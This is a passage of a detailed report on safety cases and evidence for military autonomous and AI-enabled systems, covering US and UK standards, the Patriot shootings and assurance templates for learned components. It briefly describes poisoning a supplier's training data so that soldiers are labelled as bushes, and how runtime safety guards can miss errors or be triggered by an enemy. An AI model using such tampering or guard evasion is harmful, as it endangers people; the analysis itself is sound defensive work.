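If the vehicle's maker runs the tests but skips the code analysis, the program manager, the official in charge of the purchase, must prepare a formal assessment for somebody to accept a high risk. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, a program manager can accept medium and low risks, but a high risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. This is a useful default for a system with no history, because the project has to treat missing evidence as a danger until it completes the analysis. The weakness is that a high rating can reflect a skipped task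 as well as a known hazard in the machine, and a senior official who sees many high ratings for skipped tasks may stop treating them as warnings.

Projects also skip the work without recording the risk. Whitford reported that projects often assigned a level, labelled some requirements "safety" and tested those, which is enough for level 3 at best.

Learned software raises a different problem because its behaviour depends more on its training than on its code. The maker could analyse every line of code, complete the task and avoid the high risk rating without learning why the vehicle mistakes a crouching man for a bush. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018) explains how to carry out these tasks, but the maker would still have to decide what analysis could replace reading the code.

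The maker could instead redesign the vehicle so that an independent radar can stop it whenever the vision software misses someone. The vision software might then move to the redundant category and level 2, which requires no code analysis. The radar's software would also need a rating, and the two sensors must not share a weakness.

### Tasks compared with an argument

MIL-STD-882E has the usual advantages of a prescriptive standard, but a safety case also has to explain why the results justify the claim. Under the standard, the 400 trial runs at a dummy with an orange marker could pass as in-depth, safety-specific testing unless someone asked whether the dummy resembled a soldier. A safety case does not guarantee that anyone will ask, as the Nimrod safety case showed, but it does require the contractor to write down why results with the dummy should apply to soldiers, so that a reviewer can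 challenge the reasoning.

The two systems also differ on when to stop reducing a risk. MIL-STD-882E defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition establishes who decides but provides no test for the decision. Under the British rule, the official must ask whether further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

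The Ministry of Defence accepts work done to MIL-STD-882E, but an annex to its guidance sets out what the contractor must add:

| What MIL-STD-882E provides | What the contractor must add for Britain |
|---|---|
| An optional safety assessment report | A structured argument, backed by evidence, to make it a safety case |
| A matrix of severity and probability | A way of estimating risk to life and judging whether it is ALARP and tolerable |
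| No integrity requirements for the system's design | A scheme for setting them |
| A hazard tracking system | A hazard log that meets British requirements |
| General rules on subcontractors | Assurance that British requirements reach the whole supply chain |
| No direct treatment of cyber security | Measures to protect the system and its data |
| No summary for commanders | A command summary |

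The first row causes the most trouble for a product that already exists. The British contractor must carry out the task that produces the safety assessment report, but the American contract may not have included it. The Ministry of Defence warns that such purchases can require retrospective work. The company may then have to build an argument around evidence that other engineers collected years earlier for a different purpose, which is how "apologetic" safety cases arise.

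### What Directive 3000.09 requires

MIL-STD-882E applies to any defence system. Autonomous weapons must also satisfy the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. It does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it would apply to the depot vehicle only if the army fitted a weapon, such as a machine gun.

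The directive's main concern is "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, such as a farmer whom a weapon mistakes for a soldier. It also defines failure broadly, including jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations as well as broken parts and coding errors.

The evidence has to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep each engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or ask an operator. For the armed vehicle, the test team would therefore have to include people trying to fool it, and a count of failure-free hours would not be enough.

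Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when the parts work together, and show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct its faults. The directive calls for tests after every later change to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. A new "operating state" needs its own tests, and changes in how the weapon moves between states may require another test of the whole system.

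Those rules suit software like Watchkeeper's, which has fixed modes for approaching and landing, but they suit learned perception less well. After retraining, the armed vehicle might have the same states but no longer recognise a stretcher party, so its maker would need to repeat the recognition tests as well as check the list of states.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first review, the officials verify that there are plans for adequate testing. In the second, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that someone will monitor it for changes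 in its environment, data and use. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review.

The directive sets no pass mark for any of this, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that experts thought the 2023 text made the procedure clearer without adding major new limits on development.

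Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that some weapons can operate autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy. It also describes a case in which an operator selects a formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before a swarm of drones arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator still selected the targets. A maker who tested the drones only against an intact formation would have no evidence of how they perform when searching for individual tanks.

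### Test guidance and the rules in late 2026

Two Pentagon documents add detail on testing. DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests use ordinary troops in realistic conditions. A February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, the earlier work of checking whether the design does what its engineers intended. It addresses problems the directive leaves to others, such as keeping test data separate from training data and continuing to test as a model changes. A contractor has to follow the guidebook only as far as the contract requires, but it gives buyers specific practices to ask for.

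In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cuts did not reduce testing in proportion. But under Directive 3000.09 the office sets standards for realistic tests and for data collected after fielding, and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. It now has about half as many people to check whether the services' trials were demanding enough, while the Pentagon wants many more autonomous weapons.

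The directive is due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued by early June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum refers to the Secretary of War because the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security. The deadline fell in early September, so a contractor working from the 2023 text needs to confirm that it still applies. Congress may also add rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), in its July issue, reported a committee's approval, which did not make the rules law.

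### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can detect, classify and engage targets largely automatically while its crew supervises. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down an RAF Tornado returning from a mission, killing the two airmen aboard. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq, killing its pilot.

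The RAF's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The computer's criteria for these missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types in the world, although the crew needed to recognise only those Iraq might have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The battery was also still waiting for the communications equipment that would connect it to its headquarters, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed.

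In a 2005 summary of its study of the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, almost the reverse of the conditions that the designers and instructors had prepared for.

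Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. At that rate, a trial of a thousand friendly flights past a battery would have had a 95 per cent chance of ending without a shooting. A few flights at the angle and speed of an incoming missile, with the identification signal switched off, would have been far more informative, because the computer and the crew would both have had to tell an aircraft from a threat.

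Better tests would not have been enough, however, because the army went to war without resolving counter-evidence from training exercises. The Defense Science Board noted that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed poorly in many of these exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pressed for a robust fix.

Directive 3000.09 would now require realistic testing of a new system of this kind. But supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from senior review if they target equipment such as missiles and aircraft. The exemption is understandable because a human may be too slow to stop a salvo, but it means that the three senior officials might never examine the type of weapon that killed three allied airmen.

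### Does urgency justify thinner evidence?

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it is meant to address a purchasing system that has not kept pace with technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for the command to begin operating by October 2027, with early deadlines for career fields, legal powers and the choice of commander. Counter-drone work is under similar pressure to move faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the task force in charge refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy". According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*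 (Vincent, 2026), a memo that Hegseth reissued in November was aimed at lengthy approvals.

There are serious reasons to field autonomous weapons quickly. Soldiers die in drone attacks while engineers are still testing a defence, much as British troops in Afghanistan travelled by dangerous roads while the Chinooks sat in storage. Enemy drones also change quickly, so a two-year trial may produce strong evidence about a threat that no longer exists.

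Whether trials are worth the delay can depend on how long the fighting lasts, as an invented example shows. A new anti-drone gun would save four soldiers a month but has a one-in-five chance of a hidden defect that would kill ten a month. Fielding it immediately would save two lives a month on average. Two months of trials would reveal any defect, and the army would then use the gun only if it had none, which would raise the average to 3.2 lives a month. Over a four-month war, immediate use would save 8 lives and testing first would save 6.4. Over a year, the figures are 24 and 32. Testing first saves more lives if the fighting lasts more than about five months.

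If the chance of a defect is only one in 20, the fighting would have to last just over two years before the trials were worth the delay. The argument for speed therefore depends on an estimate of how likely the gun is to be defective, and for a novel system almost the only basis for that estimate is the evidence that the army wants to skip. The example also assumes that nobody would find the defect in service, so good logs and a quick way to withdraw the gun would strengthen the case for sending it early.

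Urgency can justify accepting a larger risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk or improve anyone's understanding of it. Under MIL-STD-882E, a project can leave a task undone, record a high risk and ask a senior official to accept it, so the official knows what is missing. If the project lowers the standard of evidence instead, the record won't show the high risk, and the gun's crew may trust it as the Patriot crews trusted their system. Rushing may also fail to save time, since an army may have to ground a whole fleet after an early accident, as the British did with Watchkeeper.

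Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the June memorandum as calling for both rapid deployment without barriers and AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. These aims conflict whenever a test takes time. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) discusses a policy that places accountability within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. The commander who wants the weapon soonest may therefore be in the same chain as the person who decides whether the evidence is good enough.

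Directive 3000.09 allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The separate requirement for rigorous and realistic testing still applies, but senior officials no longer meet to verify that the testing happened. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. The 2023 directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require a list of the tests still to be done. Adding both would let a weapon reach the front quickly while setting a deadline to complete the evidence or withdraw the weapon.

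## Safety case templates for systems that learn from data

A company that has never built a learned component can take the structure of its safety case from a set of templates that the consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl, the British defence science laboratory (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). The templates were written with two systems in mind, a surveillance drone and an unarmed vehicle that carries equipment over fairly well-managed ground. The second description fits the depot vehicle almost exactly. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. Each combines diagrams of claims with several pages on what tends to go wrong.

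### From template to argument

A typical template starts from a claim that something has a desirable property, such as "the sensor detects people early enough". Nobody can test "early enough", so the engineer substitutes a testable requirement, such as that the sensor detects a person at 15 metres or more. The template then calls for a *side claim*, which explains why meeting the requirement secures the property. For the depot vehicle, the side claim is that 15 metres is enough because the vehicle stops within 6.7 metres. If the depot doubles the speed limit, the sensor still meets its requirement, but the side claim is no longer true.

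Most of the thinking about a particular system goes into the side claims. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit them from their diagrams to save space, but warn that a real safety case must state and justify them.

The requirements template covers whether the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. This is difficult to assess for a learned component, because its training images largely replace a written specification. The vehicle's software learns what counts as a person from images labelled "person". Reviewing the requirements therefore means checking that the labels are correct and that the images include people who are crouching. Even if the software detects every crouching person in testing, it may miss other crouching people.

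The hazard analysis template covers the inputs to the analysis (criteria for judging risk, a suitable method and competent people) and its outputs (dangerous scenarios, their causes and possible controls). Learned components are hard to assess against the risk criteria. A risk matrix might define "remote" as one chance in 100,000 a year, while the sensor's maker reports that the sensor misses 5 per cent of people in test images. To convert that miss rate into a yearly probability, the analyst needs to know how many people the vehicle meets, how many images it takes of each, and whether the sensor tends to miss the same person repeatedly.

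### A monitor around the learned component

Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that learned sensors were good enough to use alone. In 2021 they thought it plausible, for example, that a tracking system identifies 80 per cent of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. They proposed surrounding the learned component with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, and relying on the monitor for safety. Detectors have improved since then, but this approach doesn't depend on the exact detection rate.

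The monitor contains guards, which detect signs of trouble, and a recovery action, such as slowing down or stopping. An environment guard checks whether conditions resemble those in training. A light sensor may be enough to detect darkness, but detecting subtler differences may require a network trained to estimate its own confidence. A health guard makes small changes to the most influential parts of an image and checks whether the software's output changes. A behaviour guard checks that inputs and outputs stay within set limits, such as a lower maximum speed in rain.

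Suppose the depot vehicle's software has learned to detect orange instead of people, and a soldier in camouflage walks into its path on a bright, dry day. The light sensor's readings are normal, and the vehicle is within its speed limit. The software outputs "no person", and small changes to the image do not alter that output, so the health guard does not trigger. All three guards could be working as designed and the vehicle would still hit him. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that a health guard of this kind is unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A guard that compared the camera's output with a radar's would have a much better chance of preventing the collision.

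More cameras would not necessarily help. If five sensors are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.1 per cent of the time. But five cameras whose software was trained on the same orange-marked dummies would all miss the soldier.

Guards can also be too sensitive. If the camera takes 20 images a second and a guard raises a false alarm on one image in a thousand, the vehicle will stop about every 50 seconds. The depot's staff would soon ask somebody to switch the guard off. An enemy who knew what triggered the guard could also stop the vehicle at will.

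### Doubts about a traffic light

A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as footage of the vehicle failing to detect a crouching soldier. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that every dummy in the trials stood upright. Adelard collected examples at two workshops in 2020 with outside experts and staff from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl. The safety team adds each defeater to the diagram in red and looks for evidence against it. The defeater becomes an ordinary supported claim if the evidence is good enough, and otherwise stays in the diagram for the person accepting the risk to see.

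Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a camera that detects traffic lights. Their example claim is that the software finds the lights in 87 per cent of images that contain any. The claim would rest on tests of YOLO, a widely used object-detection program, and on the assumption that the lights in the test images resemble those the vehicle will meet.

The obvious defeater is that test results may not hold where the system is used. Another experiment suggests that this doubt is serious. Engineers trained YOLO on images from Germany, the United States and Brazil, then measured its performance on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding lights and penalises false detections. It scored 0.85 on a German test set, 0.51 on an American one and 0.55 on a Brazilian one. A claim based on the German result would have greatly overstated its performance in Brazil.

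The engineers then gave the software a map of the lights and the vehicle's position, and it found 96 per cent of red lights within 100 metres. Most of its errors were missed lights, and it seldom confused red with green, so a vehicle using the map could treat any mapped light it failed to detect as red. The templates' revised claim for such a system is that it correctly identifies 95 per cent of traffic lights in the Brazilian city of Vitória, with 60 per cent confidence, and drives itself only there.

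This claim has defeaters of its own. The map may be out of date, so the case needs evidence that someone maintains it. The experiment's report also gave few details of the conditions, so it is unclear how well the system works in heavy rain. The 60 per cent confidence level is also low. Finding 18 lights in a row would be enough to support a 95 per cent success rate at that level, but 95 per cent confidence would require finding 59 in a row.

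The engineers addressed the original doubt mainly by changing the system and making a much narrower claim in response to the evidence, which is a good outcome. A team that treated the defeater as an objection to overcome might instead have collected another thousand German images.

A separate template deals with confidence in the evidence. Like the York guidance of 2009, it covers whether a report is trustworthy as well as whether its contents support the claim. The evidence for trustworthiness needs to be trustworthy too, and the Adelard team concedes that this could become "horribly recursive". In practice a project has to stop somewhere, and it would help if the safety case recorded where it stopped and why.

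The team treats calculating overall confidence as a research problem. It usually reduces each doubt until the assessors judge that it no longer matters.

### Changes after delivery

Under the template for change, the contractor argues that the people affected have agreed on the right changes, that engineers make and install them correctly, and that the organisation can handle unforeseen changes. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that leaving a system alone can be more dangerous than changing it, for example when it has a known security flaw. They also suggest releasing updates to a few vehicles first, although the fleet will then contain several versions that must work safely around each other.

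The templates call for tests showing that a retrained component performs as well as the old one, but an equal score is not enough. Suppose the old and new software each miss ten of the 1,000 people in the test images. If the old misses were spread across different kinds of people but the new ones include all eight stretcher-bearers in the set, the update has created a serious hazard without changing the score. The comparison should therefore list which people each version missed.

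They think it is probably infeasible to use operating data from earlier versions to support a reliability claim about a learned component, because nobody can explain well enough what retraining has changed. This is stricter than the position of the statisticians who would accept the previous version's record as partial evidence for the new one.

### York's SACE method

The University of York's method sets out how to organise the engineering work that produces the evidence, a subject Adelard's templates barely cover. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages that run alongside a company's normal safety process. The university published the first edition in 2022 and revised the verification stage in July 2026.

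| Stage | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A model of the intended conditions, a list of operating scenarios, and checks on both |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | An analysis of each decision the system makes, and a checked list of dangerous scenarios |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Rules for safe behaviour, with reasons why they are sufficient |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each level of the design, with reasons why they preserve the original intent |
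| 5. Design | The design at each level and a justification for it |
| 6. Hazardous failures | An analysis of how the chosen design could fail, and the measures taken |
| 7. Operation outside the intended conditions | Tests of whether the system recognises the boundary, and a plan for crossing it |
| 8. Verification | A strategy, a plan, a log of what the testers did, and the results |

Engineers repeat stages as they learn more. For example, they may find in stage 6 that a camera chosen in stage 5 is useless in low sun, and then have to go back and add a second sensor or restrict the vehicle's use.

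Stage 2 contains the most distinctive analysis, in which the team lists, for each decision, what is really there, what the system registers as being there and what it could do. If a soldier is in the depot vehicle's path and the vehicle registers this but carries on, the decision software is at fault. If it carries on because it registers the path as clear, the fault may lie in perception. If the path is clear but the vehicle registers somebody there, it stops unnecessarily, and a lorry behind may run into it.

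For stage 8, Hawkins and colleagues advise combining mathematical proof with tests, because the model used in a proof may leave out something important about the machine or its surroundings.

### Outside the intended conditions

Most safety cases restrict a system to certain conditions. SACE also covers what happens when the system leaves those conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature falls, rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot may not detect that it has left its permitted conditions.

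The team first describes the relevant conditions outside the boundary and looks for dangerous scenarios there. It then has to show that the system detects the boundary in time, usually from indirect signs. A car that cannot measure rainfall might use the sensor that controls its wipers and treat the switch to fast wiping as its limit. This is acceptable if the wipers speed up before the rain becomes too heavy for the car. Watchkeeper's makers needed this kind of evidence for the humidity sensor that was supposed to keep the aircraft out of icing cloud.

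Engineers can build in a margin, so that a drone designed for winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour treats 12 as its limit. They may also have to stop the system from switching in and out of autonomous operation every few seconds when conditions fluctuate around the limit.

Finally, the team chooses and tests a *minimum risk strategy*, the least dangerous thing the vehicle can do outside the boundary. The depot vehicle should probably stop. But on a battlefield, a stationary vehicle full of ammunition might block the only road out, so the strategy needs as much thought as the boundary.

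Handing control to a person is often the first solution proposed, and it also needs evidence. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers took about 35 seconds to steady a car's steering after taking over from automation. The depot vehicle travels 175 metres in 35 seconds. Operators also lose skill when they rarely drive, and handovers will usually be needed when conditions are worst.

SACE acknowledges that it can only address outside conditions that somebody has imagined. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input and leaves law and ethics to other guidance. York's 2025 BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument places methods like SACE inside a wider safety case that covers ethical questions and general-purpose AI models.

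### A ship that avoids collisions

*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) applies industrial safety standards to a hypothetical uncrewed ship. Groom formerly headed the Ministry of Defence's maritime regulator. On the ship, a neural network identifies other vessels from camera images, and other software plans a route that follows the navigation rules. Radar provides a second source of information.

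Barker and colleagues first classify the technology under IEC TR 5469, an international technical report from 2024. Class 1 covers AI that existing safety standards can handle, such as a fixed set of rules. Class 2 covers AI that needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. Class 3 covers AI whose risk known methods cannot reduce to an acceptable level. The ship's network is in Class 2 because it does not learn at sea and has radar to back it up. If it kept learning during the voyage and worked without the radar, it would probably be in Class 3, and they would not let it perform a safety function by itself.

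They then work through one property, whether anyone can specify what the network should recognise. They call the resulting measures quantitative but give no numbers, so the right-hand column below adds invented ones.

| Evidence | What the maker must specify | A possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | How fully the images cover what the ship will meet | 300 images for each of 180 combinations of vessel, weather, light and sea state |
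| Type of data | Object classes, weather, regions and backgrounds | Every class of vessel known on the planned route |
| Quality of labels | Labelling rules and independent checks on a random sample | No errors in 300 labels |
| People labelling | A minimum number of independent labellers | Two for each image, and a third if they disagree |
| Robustness | Tests based on international guidance | No more than 1 per cent of vessels lost when testers add spray or glare |

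These thresholds would require 54,000 images. An error-free sample of 300 labels would give 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of all labels are wrong. Without such figures, a maker with 2,000 images and one with 200,000 could both say they had specified the amount of data.

The qualitative evidence concerns the organisation. Barker and colleagues want a management system for AI, clear oversight of decisions, and an assessment of bias, inconsistent behaviour and unsafe failures. They also want incident reports and feedback from people who deal with the ship. The safety case might include minutes showing that a named manager could delay a release and once did, or a record of how engineers responded when a harbour pilot complained about a late turn. Such evidence helps a reader decide whether to trust the test results, but it cannot replace them, because a well-governed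 company can still train a network that fails to detect kayaks.

The worked example does not provide a full evidence set. The maker would also have to test the cameras, the route planning and the way the software combines radar with vision, and show that the two sensors do not share a weakness. For example, a small wooden boat reflects radar poorly and is hard to see at dusk, so both sensors could miss it at the same time.

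Barker and colleagues recommend starting with remote control, then letting the software propose actions for a person to approve, and finally allowing full autonomy. Each step produces evidence for the next, but only if the ship records what the software would have done whenever an operator overrules it.

### What a test set can show

A score on a set of images is an average, so it can be high even when the software fails in rare cases. If ten of 10,000 test images show someone lying in snow, software that misses all ten can still score 99.9 per cent.

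The score may also measure the wrong thing, because it treats each image separately, while a vehicle sees each person many times. Suppose software misses 24 per cent of the people in each image, and the camera takes 20 images a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone for a whole second would be less than one in a trillion. Bloomfield and colleagues give figures for a pedestrian tracker that missed 24 per cent of the people in individual images and lost track of 22 per cent of people for most of the time. This suggests that the software kept missing the same people, so extra images of them helped very little.

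A fixed test set is even weaker evidence when an enemy can tamper with the data. An attacker with access to a supplier's data might label every soldier wearing a certain patch as a bush. If the test images come from the same supplier, they will have the same false labels, and the test will count the software as correct when it classifies those soldiers as bushes.

Both groups want more evidence than test accuracy. Bloomfield and colleagues think results on general image collections are unlikely to support a claim about a particular use. They would combine those results with simulation, field trials and tests on images from that use, deliberately choose difficult cases, and restrict the system's first deployment. Hawkins and colleagues want test cases for every safety requirement, for combinations of conditions and for rare but dangerous events. They also accept that there is no agreed standard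 for how much testing is enough. Both approaches are sensible, but they cover enemy action less than weather. A military buyer would have to add its own test images and a test team that plays the enemy.

### Filling in the boxes

A template makes it easier to produce a document that looks like a safety case. In York's diagrams, the verification plan supports both the claim that the tests were sufficient and the claim that the test equipment was representative. A hurried contractor could cite the plan for both claims without checking whether the reasons it gives are good enough to support them. Adelard suggests answering many defeaters with a review by suitably qualified people, which a project can record as complete after one meeting. The Nimrod team had a place to record every hazard but did not assess the one that proved fatal.

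Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated that engineers might fill in a template without thinking through the argument. They contrast a legal form for a will, where the user only fills in details, with a blank document that handles the formatting and leaves the writing to the author. They want their templates to be "scaffolding" that helps engineers develop their own understanding. Hawkins and colleagues similarly offer a general form for the argument without insisting on a particular structure. A contractor who is short of time may still just fill in the blanks. A reviewer could check for this by replacing the system's name with that of a different machine. If the argument reads just as well, it still lacks the reasoning about the particular system that a safety case needs.

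Newer work extends templates to AI whose developers discover its abilities only after training it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that earlier templates, including Adelard's, cover too few kinds of claim, argument and evidence. They sort evidence into seven families, from experiments to field data, and offer reusable patterns for common problems. For example, when there is no reliable right answer to check the AI against, the developer can argue that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces. For the depot vehicle, that would mean comparing it with a soldier driving a lorry, which would first require finding out how often such drivers hit people.

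Lee and colleagues also want test and monitoring results to update the safety case automatically. This would help when software changes every three weeks, since a failed test could immediately mark a claim as unsupported. But it could make box-filling worse if new results kept going into an argument that nobody had reread.

None of these authors names a military system in service whose safety case used the templates. When Adelard finished its report, it had yet to try its templates on a specific autonomous vehicle, but planned to do so next. York illustrates SACE with machines such as office robots, cars and insulin pumps. Barker's ship is hypothetical, and Lee and colleagues tested their approach on software that helps a government assess tenders. Few military safety cases are public, so a defence contractor may have used one of the methods without saying so.

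## The Ministry of Defence's rules for artificial intelligence

Ministry of Defence (MOD) staff who buy or use artificial intelligence must follow the MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, whereas companies can ignore the York and Adelard templates. JSP 936 covers software that identifies objects in surveillance images, autonomous systems and language models for personnel work. It excludes only low-risk tools such as predictive text and ordinary office assistants.

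The directive, Part 1, dates from November 2024. The MOD called it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development, and told teams that could not yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The MOD also promised a Part 2 with detailed guidance. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military ethics website, Part 2 includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but the public cannot read it. The Defence AI Centre published a separate handbook in 2026, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of the evidence the MOD expects from suppliers. The MOD promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but no revised version appears to be public.

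### Who approves a system

Under JSP 936, each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. Ethical risk here includes physical injury and unreliable performance.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second most senior civil servant in the MOD, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
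| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible, such as the army, which may delegate the decision |

The rating reflects the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. For a novel system, the main doubt is whether the safeguards work. The depot vehicle's team could assume that the vehicle's sensor detects people, rate the remaining risk as minor and get approval locally before any trial has tested the assumption. Issue 4 of Defence Standard 00-056 avoided this problem by matching evidence to the risk *without* safeguards. A careful team could do the same by leaving each safeguard out of the rating until it has evidence that the safeguard works.

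Each major organisation in the MOD must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who ensures that its projects have suitable checks. The organisation's board must also send the department an annual statement, backed by evidence that an auditor can examine. The risk owner, not the RAISO, must judge whether the safety evidence is adequate, and must keep doing so for as long as the system is in use.

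The Ministry of Defence also accepts that some uses of AI are too hard to check, and says its staff "must not" adopt AI in those cases. It gives no test for recognising such a case.

### What the team has to show

Most of the evidence concerns the operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed the AI for. The team must define these conditions, set performance targets for them and show that the AI meets the targets, with a level of confidence that suits the risk. Tests must cover the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic rare cases, and must show that the system behaves safely outside it. If the product comes from the civilian market, the team must identify how military use differs and test for any loss of performance.

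The MOD requires three separate sets of data for a learned component. Engineers train the component on the first and use the second to decide when to stop training. A separate team uses the third, the verification data, for an independent check. The MOD also requires a record of where all the data came from and a description of the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.

These rules might not have exposed the problem with the orange marker on the trial dummy. Suppose the vehicle's maker takes 30,000 images of the marked dummy and divides them into three separate sets. Each set would pass the MOD's recommended check that it has the same characteristics as the original collection, because the dummy wears orange in all of them. Collecting the verification data separately would be much more likely to reveal the problem, but the MOD only recommends this "where possible". A buyer could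 require it in the contract.

After release, the MOD's staff must monitor the system's performance and surroundings to confirm that it is still working within its design conditions. They must do this at an "appropriate rate", which could mean every second for a vehicle among pedestrians or every month for a logistics planner. If severe harm is occurring, they must halt the system safely until they can manage the risk.

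The team must analyse any safety risks specific to the AI and include them in the wider system's safety case, rather than write a separate one. A hazard in a vehicle's vision software, for example, therefore goes to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

### Replacing the trace from requirement to code

For software, the MOD's main safety standard is Defence Standard 00-055, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). A programmable element is software or a chip that engineers can customise. The Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), its regulator's code of practice for weapons and explosives, lists the standard's six objectives. The supplier has to:

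1. Define safety requirements that manage the software's contribution to hazards.
2. Preserve the intent of those requirements as designers break them down.
3. Demonstrate that the software meets them.
4. Identify and reduce hazardous behaviour, including in how the software generates and uses data.
5. Establish confidence in proportion to the software's contribution to the risk.
6. Address the safety consequences of behaviour that adapts.

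In conventional software, engineers meet the second objective by tracing each requirement to more detailed ones. For example, "notice a person at 15 metres" might become "if three radar readings in a row show an object within 15 metres, apply the brakes". Learned software contains no such rule, so engineers usually cannot trace the requirement to that level of detail.

Under JSP 936, the team must instead demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements *together* meet the intent of the original requirement. For the depot vehicle, the data requirements might call for images of people at 15 metres and beyond, in army clothing, in all 36 combinations of light, weather and posture. The team would also explain how the training method handles rare cases, such as people lying in snow.

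Data requirements are weaker evidence than a trace to code. An inspector can read the braking rule and know what the software will do with three radar readings, but can learn from the data requirements only what kinds of examples were used in training. The training images could meet every requirement and still share a feature that nobody thought to list.

The MOD's documents also differ in how much they rely on testing. JSP 936 accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a learned system, and relies on overall performance under test. The regulator's code of practice for weapons warns that most programs are too complex to test completely, and calls a rigorous development process "the only viable method" of reducing hazards from coding errors. For learned software, that process would have to cover how the team chose and labelled its training images, since a training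 program with no coding errors will still produce a dangerous sensor from bad data.

The contractor normally follows an established civil standard and shows how it meets the six objectives. The Ministry of Defence has already worked out instructions for using three sets of civil standards, for industrial electronics, aircraft software and aircraft hardware, but these were written with conventional designs in mind. Standard 00-055 covers machine learning but, the Ministry notes, no other kind of AI. For a technology that the standard does not cover, the contractor has to propose its own strategy and get the safety committee's agreement.

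### Which duties reach the contractor

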